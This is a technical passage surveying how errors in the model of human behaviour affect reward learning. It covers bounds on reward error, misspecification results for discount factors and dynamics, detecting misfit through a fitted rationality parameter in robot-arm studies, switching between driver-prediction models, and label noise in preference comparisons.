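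For example, suppose an action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A $\theta$ near 0 favours low actions and a $\theta$ near 1 favours high ones. The record contains one action, 0.99, so a Boltzmann learner infers a $\theta$ near 1. The person's true $\theta$ is below 0.001, but for such values she overrates a tiny interval around 0.99 so much that her probability density there is a billion times what the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough that she picks from it once in a thousand choices, the KL divergence is only about 0.02. (The published example puts the action at exactly 1, where the formula gives a reward of zero for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so it needs this small change to work.)

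This person would produce the misleading record only once in a thousand tries, and a learner that watched her for longer would mostly see ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions in the record.

### A limit on the expected error

Their positive theorem rules out such peaks by requiring strong log-concavity. There must be a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the function

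$$h(\theta) = \frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \log \pi(a \mid s;\theta)$$

is concave, which means that it never bends upwards.

If we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward parameters, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

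With unlimited data, the inferred reward fits the data better than the true reward does under the learner's model, but by at most $D$ per choice, because no model can predict the person better than her own policy does. The fit worsens by at least $\frac{c}{2}$ times the squared distance from the inferred reward, so the true reward must be close to the inferred one. This argument needs the condition only for the learner's model. The published proof also imposes it on the person, and drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, although that term can be negative.

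For the rater, $c$ depends on which rewards the learner considers. If it allows gaps from −3 to 3, $c$ is 0.045 and the theorem limits the squared error to 1.24, while the actual squared error is 0.25. If it allows gaps from −6 to 6, $c$ falls to 0.0025 and the limit rises to about 23. People almost always choose correctly when the gap is large, so their choices provide little information about its exact size.

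The upper limit on the error in the learned reward falls as $D$ falls, but the actual error can still rise after a particular refinement of the human model. The theorem therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than Hong and colleagues' conclusion that refining the human model will steadily improve the learned reward.

### When the condition fails

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with an ice cream example. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive.

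Planning can violate this condition, even though it seems natural for a single choice. In the paper's counterexample, a person on a small grid can go up, which is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$. Suppose her best alternative is worth 6. She goes up when $\theta$ is 2 or 8, because going up is then worth 8, but takes the alternative when $\theta$ is 5, because going up is then worth only 5. If the learner sees her go up, low and high values of $\theta$ both explain it well, and a small error in the human model can determine which fits best.

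The person in this example has no bias. Anyone who plans ahead chooses the best of several possible futures, and the value of the best one tends to be convex in the reward, which works against log-concavity. The condition also fails when behaviour doesn't depend on some part of the reward, because $c$ is then zero. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead came close to this case, since they merged in much the same way under all four rewards.

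### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also work out how large $D$ can be for two kinds of bias. In the first, the person has false beliefs about what her actions lead to. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between her transition probabilities and the learner's. With $|A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$,

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

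For a short-sighted person who uses the discount factor $\gamma^*$ when the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$,

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit for short-sightedness is 500, whereas a model that guesses evenly among the five actions never has a divergence above $\ln 5$, about 1.6. The harm therefore approaches zero as the bias does (if $c$ is positive), but the formulas give no useful estimate of the harm from a bias of realistic size.

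### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues measured both errors in simulations of less extreme cases. They began with three 8-by-4 grid worlds, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer "waypoint" worth 1 and some lava worth nothing. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner assumed that the planner was noisy but unbiased, and inferred the value of the goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

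Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they headed for the distant goal despite the lava. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In all three worlds, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The same false belief caused a larger reward error in one world than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

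The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner used 10,000 observations to infer which of 32 candidate positions was the pad's. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others were still learning the game. The result for players who were still learning agrees with the guarantee in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* for people whose own reward estimates approach the truth.

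In the last experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's human model was a mixture that followed the imitation policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

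This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The imitation policy also served as the true human, so the model was exactly right at $\alpha = 1$. Every mixture gave each human action at least $\alpha$ times its true probability, which keeps the divergence below $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.5$. In practice, someone improving a human model doesn't know the true policy, so they can't move straight towards it.

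### Which departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a learner would infer from unlimited data if the person doesn't behave as its model assumes. They check whether the learned reward and the true one have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. They don't measure the distance between the two rewards.

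A Boltzmann learner provably finds the right optimal policies, even if the person's errors don't follow the exponential formula, as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each state most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no similar tolerance for departures from its model.

The rater with a bonus of 0.5 meets this requirement for answers A and B, because she still picks A more often. With a bonus of 1.5 she picks B more often, and the learner gets the order wrong. So a systematic error is harmless if it never changes which option the person favours. That is hard to ensure across many questions, since even a bonus of 0.5 reverses the order when the shorter answer is better by only 0.3.

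Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to do this only if the person is also a Boltzmann chooser, though $\beta$ may differ. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The learner correctly infers which route is best but concludes that the other two are equally good.

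| How the person differs from the learner's Boltzmann model | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Different $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| Different error rates, with the best action always likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| A worse action likeliest in some state | No | No |
| Different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Different beliefs about the dynamics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

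The table assumes unlimited data. With few choices, as Ghosal and colleagues found, overestimating $\beta$ can do serious damage.

### Tiny errors in the discount factor or dynamics

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the discount factor is wrong, there is no guarantee of a similar ranking of policies, however small the error. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would at least lead to a similar ranking.

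This happens because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. She discounts by 0.98 per step, but the learner assumes 0.99. The learner has found a reward that fits her behaviour and correctly makes going straight to work worth 5 more than stopping. A second reward is the same, except that it adds 990 for reaching the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, these changes cancel exactly (990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), so the second reward fits just as well. At her real discount factor, they add 10 to the value of stopping (990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10), so the second reward wrongly makes stopping worth 5 more than going straight to work.

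A system that planned with a discount factor of 0.99 in the same town would still send her straight to work, because the changes cancel there. The harm appears when the system uses the reward with a different discount factor. It can also appear if her discount factor of 0.98 is a mistake, because rewards that produce the same behaviour at 0.98 may rank the routes differently at 0.99.

Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a person believes that a move to the right takes her right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Consider one reward that gives 1 for any rightward step, and a second that gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. She expects an average of 1 from choosing "right" under either reward, so she behaves identically under both. If every move in fact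 goes straight, "right" is the best direction under the first reward and the worst under the second.

### Why the two answers differ

Skalse and Abate criticise the assumptions behind the positive theorem. They call strong log-concavity opaque, since Hong and colleagues leave open how often it holds, and they point out that behaviour usually fits more than one reward. The experiments also avoid this ambiguity, because the learner in each one inferred a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. It could not add a large bonus at the café and subtract it later.

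The café example, however, needs very large rewards that almost cancel. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger these rewards must be. If the learner could not add or subtract more than 10 at any step, an error of 0.01 could shift the comparison by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. They analyze the worst case, so one badly misleading pair of rewards rules out a guarantee, even if such pairs are rare.

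Skalse and Abate also measure reward error differently. Their STARC distance first removes differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, then scales both rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Errors in the discount factor or dynamics, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. This is a large error, but not "nearly orthogonal" as Skalse and Abate describe it, because by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

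The two measures can disagree completely, as they do for these inferred gaps between two answers:

| True gap | Inferred gap | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.0016 | 1 |

The error in the top row could come from assuming half the correct $\beta$, and it doesn't change the ranking. The error in the bottom row reverses the ranking, but at $\beta = 1$ it changes the predicted choices by only one percentage point. Cases like this help explain why Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a fixed overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can lie in parts of the reward that don't affect the ranking.

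Whether the reversal matters depends on how the loss is measured. STARC bounds the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, and choosing the wrong answer loses all of that difference, which is 0.02 in absolute terms. If two rewards never differ by more than $e$ at any step, optimising the wrong one loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total, in any environment. Squared distance is therefore more useful than Skalse and Abate suggest when the reward varies smoothly with its parameters and its scale has a fixed meaning, but it is a poor guide when only the ranking matters.

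Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward parameters because they believe the loss in performance in a new environment can't be bounded without knowing that environment. This is too pessimistic for smoothly varying rewards, given the bound above, although with $\gamma = 0.98$ a reward difference of 0.01 per step could still reduce the total discounted reward by 1. Skalse and Abate show that even a correct human model can't guarantee the right optimal policies after the dynamics change if the learner has observed someone in only one environment and places no restrictions on the reward.

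Watching the person in several environments can restore a guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights of limited size. If the expert follows the learner's model, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$ over $n$ rounds of demonstrations. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the task, the limit on the loss gains a term proportional to the expert's own shortfall. For a wrong noise level, that shortfall is at most a constant times the square of the relative error, so a 20% error can produce four times the shortfall of a 10% error. The shortfall arises even though the ranking stays the same, because performance is also measured by how close the amount of randomness is to the right level. The guarantee requires that one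 reward close to the true one explain the expert's behaviour in every environment, and an expert who misunderstands only one of them may not meet that condition.

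## Detecting that the model of the person does not fit

Nobody can calculate Hong and colleagues' divergence from behaviour alone, but a learner can still check whether any reward in its hypothesis space explains what the person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using $\beta$ for this check. If even the best-fitting reward needs a low $\beta$, no reward in the robot's hypothesis space explains the person's input well, and the robot should learn less from it.

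An ordinary Bayesian update doesn't reveal that the model fits badly, because the probabilities of the candidate rewards must add up to one even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose a robot considers two possible goals, and someone steers its arm towards a third. Her movement has a probability of one in a million if she is heading for the first goal, and one in a billion if she is heading for the second. If the robot starts from even odds, it becomes 99.9% sure that she wants the first. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect with a simulated arm. As the arm moved along the best path to an unknown goal, the probability the robot assigned to one of the known goals quickly rose to 1.

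### Inferring the reward and β together

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues keep a joint belief $b(\theta, \beta)$ over the reward weights and $\beta$. After each demonstrated trajectory $\xi$ with features $f(\xi)$, the robot updates it:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto b(\theta, \beta)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top f(\xi))}{\sum_{\bar\xi} \exp(\beta\,\theta^\top f(\bar\xi))}$$

The robot considers only weight vectors of length 1, so that the values of $\beta$ for different rewards are comparable. Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's "situational confidence". When $\beta$ is zero, a demonstration leaves the robot's belief about the reward unchanged.

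Suppose a robot considers two rewards that disagree about each of ten comparisons, always by a gap of 1. The person's answers agree with the first reward six times and with the second four times. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, the robot assigns the first reward a probability of 99.8%. If it instead starts with $\beta$ equally likely to be 3 or 0.1, it ends up assigning almost all the probability to $\beta = 0.1$ and only 55% to the first reward.

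How a robot should respond to a low $\beta$ depends on its task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could stop and ask what she meant, while a robot that she only occasionally corrects could ignore the correction and carry on.

### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's model included three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how near it came to the laptop. The prior was uniform over 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

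| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward with a high $\beta$, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low $\beta$ for every reward |
| The same, from another starting position | No | A low $\beta$ for some demonstrations, but a high $\beta$ for avoiding the laptop for others |
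| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right reward from all 12 together |

In the first two rows, the method worked as intended. The most probable $\beta$ was 100 for one of the best laptop demonstrations alone but about 1 for all 12 pooled, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right reward.

The third row shows a false match. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot had a feature that explained those paths, so it confidently inferred the wrong reward. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly produced a low $\beta$.

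In the fourth row, the robot had the right feature but defined it differently from the people. It summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the best trajectory lowered the cup immediately and then moved it along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems a sensible way to keep it near the table, but the robot interpreted this as poor execution.

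The fitted $\beta$ also depends on which trajectories the demonstration is compared with. To approximate the sum over all trajectories, Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500, each optimal under a random weighting of the known features. For a given reward, the most likely $\beta$ is above zero only if the demonstration scores better than the sample's average. A sample of worse trajectories would therefore make the same demonstration seem to fit the model better. Near-duplicates in the sample would also shift the estimate.

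### Pushing the arm away from a laptop

When a person pushes a moving robot, the robot has to interpret the push almost immediately, and the joint update is too slow for that. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes its arm away. Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for the laptop, and the push happens to lower the cup a little. If the robot treats every push as evidence about the features it knows, it will conclude that the person wants the cup lower.

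Bobu and colleagues avoid this by checking whether the push was an efficient way to change the known features. The robot first works out how the push $u$ would bend the rest of its planned trajectory and what features the bent trajectory would have. It then finds $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have produced the same features. In their human model, people prefer good trajectories but also dislike effort, at a cost of $\lambda\lVert u \rVert^2$. All the pushes that lead to the same features earn the same reward, so the reward cancels when the robot compares them, and only the effort remains. With a standard approximation to the sum over those pushes,

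$$P(u \mid \beta) \propto \beta^{k/2} \exp\left(-\beta\lambda\left[\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right]\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of independent directions in which she can push. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the most likely value:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Suppose she can push sideways or down, so $k = 2$, and $\lambda = 1$. To get the cup away from the laptop, she pushes with 4 units of force sideways and 1 down. One unit down alone would have lowered the cup just as much, so $\hat\beta = 1/(17 - 1)$, or about 0.06. If she had wanted the cup lower, she might have pushed with 4 units down and half a unit sideways. The gentlest push that would have lowered the cup as much is 4 units down, so $\hat\beta = 1/(16.25 - 16) = 4$.

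The formula measures how much effort she wasted, not what share of the push that was, so a sideways nudge of half a unit to avoid the laptop would also get a $\hat\beta$ of 4. This does little harm, because such a weak push hardly changes the height of the cup.

The robot uses $\hat\beta$ and the change in features to calculate $p$, the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. It then moves its estimate of the reward weights by

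$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\, p\, \left[f(\xi_{\text{bent}}) - f(\xi_{\text{planned}})\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Earlier methods in effect fixed $p$ at 1. When $p$ is near zero, the robot yields to the push but doesn't change its idea of what she wants.

To calculate $p$, the robot needs examples of $\hat\beta$ for both kinds of push. Bobu and colleagues recorded another 12 people correcting the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person, and then varied which features the robot knew. The estimates were higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p-value 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct unknown features still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend to teach it.

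A final study tested the method while the robot was learning. Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Everyone tried both a robot that estimated $\beta$ and one with a fixed $\beta$. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up with a trajectory closer to the desired one ($p = 0.001$), and its weights moved around less during learning ($p = 0.0025$). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed detectably between the methods. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated $\beta$ ($p = 0.0046$), but they didn't think it understood the task better. That makes sense, because ignoring corrections that don't fit its features doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

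### What a low β can mean

A low $\beta$ may come from a careless person or a missing feature. Learning less is reasonable in both cases, but the two problems have different remedies. Suppose the fitted $\beta$ is 0.1. If the person is careless, she still picks the better of two options 52.5% of the time when the gap is 1. Around 900 comparisons would typically make the robot 99% sure which option is better. If she is choosing carefully by the distance from the laptop, more comparisons won't help until the robot has a feature for that distance.

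Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from an error in the Boltzmann model. The table demonstrations illustrate a third possible cause of a low $\beta$, a feature that the robot has but defines badly. A fourth is that the person cares only slightly about the task, which lowers the estimated $\beta$ because the method fixes the length of the weight vector.

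Other evidence can help narrow down the explanation. If the robot has already measured a high $\beta$ for the person on a task with a known reward, carelessness is less likely, although the new task may be harder to demonstrate. The robot can also ask her to repeat the movement. Her paths will scatter if she is careless, but will all bend the same way if she is avoiding the laptop.

But a systematic error, such as a false belief about how the joystick works, will also make all her paths bend the same way. If the robot responds by adding a feature for "keep to the left", its model will fit her behaviour very well but treat her mistake as a preference.

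The check can also miss a systematic error, such as that of the commuter who always overrates the coast road and still fits the Boltzmann model perfectly. An error produces a low $\beta$ only if no reward in the hypothesis space can explain it, and a larger space contains rewards that can explain more errors. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces. They propose collecting more varied input, since one wrong reward is less likely to explain behaviour in many different situations. That works for the laptop and the person's body, which the robot can see in different arrangements, but not for a bias that affects the person's behaviour in every situation.

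### Asking for the missing goal or feature

A robot that has detected a misfit can ask for help. Zurek and colleagues study a robot that helps a person steer an arm by guessing which of several known tasks she is attempting. For each task, it estimates $\beta$ from how much worse, per step, her path so far is than the best path for that task. Her share of the control is the smaller of 1 and $1/\hat\beta$ for the most likely task, so she keeps a quarter of the control when that $\hat\beta$ is 4. If $\hat\beta$ is below a threshold for every known task, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a new reward from them and adds it to its list.

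In the test with the unknown goal, $\hat\beta$ stayed low for all the known goals, which would have left the person in full control. A robot that relied on its belief would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong place. Zurek and colleagues report that in a user study their method beat earlier ones on tasks missing from the robot's list and still did well on known tasks. But the method assumes that a low $\hat\beta$ means a new task, so a clumsy user could trigger the request for demonstrations and then teach the robot her mistakes.

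Full demonstrations are inefficient for teaching one missing feature, because they also show how to trade it off against everything else. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* proposes a new kind of input called a feature trace. After the push away from the laptop produces a low $\hat\beta$, the robot asks the person to place the arm above the laptop and move it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this several times, from different heights and in different directions. The robot assumes that the missing feature's value falls steadily along each trace, from about 1 to about 0, and trains a neural network to reproduce this decrease. A trace of 39 arm positions yields 741 ordered pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of data. The robot then uses the original push to learn how much the new feature matters.

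The training allows for slips by applying the Boltzmann model to each pair of positions. The feature lies between 0 and 1, so the model gives even the two ends of a trace at most a 73% probability of being in the right order, which leaves a lot of room for slips. But the training doesn't allow for a person who misunderstands which feature the robot needs.

In tests on a real arm, an expert taught one missing feature at a time (distance from a laptop, from the table or from a person). Whatever the amount of data, the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a neural network trained on full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more arm positions (61 on average, against 39 for the traces). Twelve people new to the method then taught the same three features in a simulator. Their features were much more accurate than random ones and did not differ significantly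 from the expert's ($p = 0.096$), although 12 people are too few to show that the two were equally good.

The researchers told participants which feature to teach. It is harder for people to notice on their own what the robot lacks, and some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn from demonstrations instead of corrections. The person teaches each feature separately with traces before showing how to combine them.

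### Features the person neglected

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person didn't attend to it. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that she passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, f_i(\xi)\right)$$

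If the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ for the laptop is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i \approx 0$) or may not have been paying attention to it ($\beta_i \approx 0$).

The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with simulations in which a person does or doesn't attend to it, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that most people wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, assuming a high $\beta_i$ for the named feature in the new ones and for the other features in the old ones.

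This test assumes that people's actions vary more in the features they neglect. If a person tilts the cup by the same ten degrees every time because she misjudges the angle, the variance is low, and the robot infers that she controlled the angle carefully. The systematic error therefore makes the robot less likely to ask about the angle.

In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave corrective demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the quality of the robot's choices changed, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available trajectories. Naming the feature led to an average gain of 2.1 percentage points, while the other two conditions led to losses of 1.8 and 1.6 points ($p < 0.001$ for both comparisons).

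Much of that gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it applied the same $\beta$ to every feature in all the demonstrations, it lost 1.7 points even after naming the feature. When it used the feature-specific values in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly because it justifies the robot's assumption about what the person was attending to. Merker and colleagues did find that people reported emphasising the named feature, while those who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

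The study doesn't show whether the method can distinguish neglect from indifference, because the researchers told all the participants to care about every feature and the robot always named the right feature.

The same team's *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, since someone who struggled to control a feature the first time may struggle again. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative about the reward. Because most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in those.

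In simulations with one or two neglected features, this approach beat the standard method, which keeps the misleading beliefs, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the robot asked more questions. People who judge only the distance from the laptop don't reveal how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

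Another 12 people answered ten questions per task on a computer. Both the edited beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward, and using both helped by more than the sum of their separate effects ($p = 0.002$ for the interaction). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One said they weren't sure how far to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. Both comments point to a risk that people will weigh features the robot doesn't name, although its human model assumes they ignore them. As in the earlier study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the experiment tested the questions but not whether the robot could identify those features itself.

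Physical demand averaged 3.8 on a standard workload scale, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had given demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but not significantly.

### Rigid and flexible models of drivers

A flexible neural network doesn't need anyone to list the features that people care about. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, compare such a network with a planning-based model of drivers. They aim to predict where a car will go, and never check whether the planning model's reward is the driver's real one.

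The planning model assumes that drivers choose trajectories by the Boltzmann formula. Its reward has a few features, such as keeping to the speed limit, driving smoothly, staying clear of other cars and stopping at stop signs. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings of real traffic, and the model predicts the trajectory with the highest reward. The network learns directly from recordings, with no built-in assumptions about what drivers want. Both models take as input ten time steps of movement and the car's general path, such as which exit it will take from a roundabout, and predict the next 30 time steps.

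Sun and colleagues tested the models under three kinds of change. In the first experiment, they trained the models on cars leaving a roundabout by one exit and tested them on all the exits. In the second, they trained on one map and tested on others. In the third, they trained on every map and added random noise to the observed positions at test time. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions.

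| Model | Familiar exit | New exits | Familiar map | New maps | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.527 | 2.965 | 0.367 | 1.691 | 0.356 | 7.086 |
| Planning model | 0.721 | 0.80 | 0.822 | 1.063 | 0.819 | 1.043 |

The network was more accurate in every familiar setting but much less accurate after every change. On new exits, it sometimes predicted sharp turns towards the exit it knew from training, or drove through obstacles. Sun and colleagues suggest that such models fit the data for the wrong reasons. For example, a network may learn to predict braking from the brake lights without learning what makes drivers brake.

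The planning model's errors were more stable because they came mainly from its fixed assumptions. The model leaves out drivers' biases and some of what they care about, so some of the movements it predicts are unnatural. Its predictions also stuck to the given path, even when the recordings listed the wrong one. But its assumption that drivers stay on the road and avoid collisions still held on the new exits and maps.

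### Four ways to notice a bad prediction

Sun and colleagues wanted to use the network in ordinary situations and switch to the planning model when the network was likely to fail. They compared four ways of deciding when to switch.

- An ensemble consists of five copies of the network, trained from different random starting points. The system switches when their predicted final positions disagree.
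- A discriminator is a network trained to tell real recordings of past movement from artificial ones. The system switches when a new recording doesn't look like the training data.
- A classifier looks at the situation and the network's prediction, and judges whether the prediction is bad. For training, the researchers labelled a prediction as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average.
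- An online check waits to see what the driver does, and switches if the prediction made those movements improbable. The idea comes from the same line of work as situational confidence.

The next table gives the average error in metres after each change, when the system switches between the two models. Sun and colleagues report no result for the discriminator on new maps.

| Method of switching | New exits | New maps | Noisy data |
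|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.270 | 0.937 | 2.269 |
| Discriminator | 0.912 | – | 1.465 |
| Classifier | 0.680 | 0.742 | 1.059 |
| Online check after 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.846 | 1.521 |
| Online check after 30 steps | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.902 |

All the methods were far better than using the network alone. The ensemble was the weakest on new exits and noisy data because its members often made the same wrong prediction. They were trained on the same data in the same way, which may favour similar solutions. On new exits, the ensemble identified about 83% of bad predictions, only slightly fewer than the classifier's 85%, but its average error was nearly twice as large. This can happen when the few bad predictions a method misses are the worst ones.

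The online check was right every time after 30 steps, but the prediction covers only 30 steps, so the driver has by then completed the movement the system was supposed to forecast. After five steps, the check was less reliable, and on new exits and noisy data the system did slightly or considerably worse than one that always used the planning model. Sun and colleagues recommend the online check as a fallback alongside a faster method.

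The classifier worked surprisingly well, given that it learned only from familiar situations. The network had made enough mistakes there for the classifier to learn what a bad prediction looks like, such as one in which a car leaves the road or drives past a stop sign. Such mistakes look the same on a new exit. On new exits and new maps, the system with the classifier beat both the network and the planning model. On noisy data, it did about as well as the planning model alone, because it switched to that model almost every time. In familiar settings, the system's error stayed within about a centimetre of the network's. The classifier would probably miss a prediction that looks plausible but is wrong.

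That weakness would be more serious in reward inference. Every driver eventually showed where she was going, so the researchers could use the outcome to label each prediction. Nobody has a similar record of people's true rewards. A classifier could therefore learn to detect an inferred reward that predicts behaviour badly, but not one that predicts behaviour well by treating a consistent mistake as something the person wants.

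## Training on comparisons that contain mistakes

Engineers who train robots and language models on large sets of comparisons seldom model what the raters believed or overlooked. Most treat a mistake as a wrong label, meaning that the dataset marks one option as preferred when the rater preferred the other. If wrong labels occur at random, adjusting the training loss can cancel their effect on average, and a filter can find many of them. Both methods can fail when mistakes depend on the options being compared.

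### Labels that flip at a constant rate

Let $g$ be the difference in reward between answers A and B, and let $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ be the logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$. The constant-flip model assumes that the rater chooses by this rule and that the label then reverses with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(g))$$

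The table gives the share of labels that favour the worse answer. The last column replaces flips with a lower $\beta$, chosen so that the share matches the flip model's at a gap of 1.

| Gap | $\beta = 1$, no flips | $\beta = 1$, 10% flips | $\beta = 0.78$, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 10% | 0.9% |

Errors caused by a low $\beta$ almost disappear on easy pairs, whereas random flips with $\varepsilon = 10\%$ keep the error rate at 10% or higher however easy the pair is. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same flip model with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, because a random answer is right half the time.

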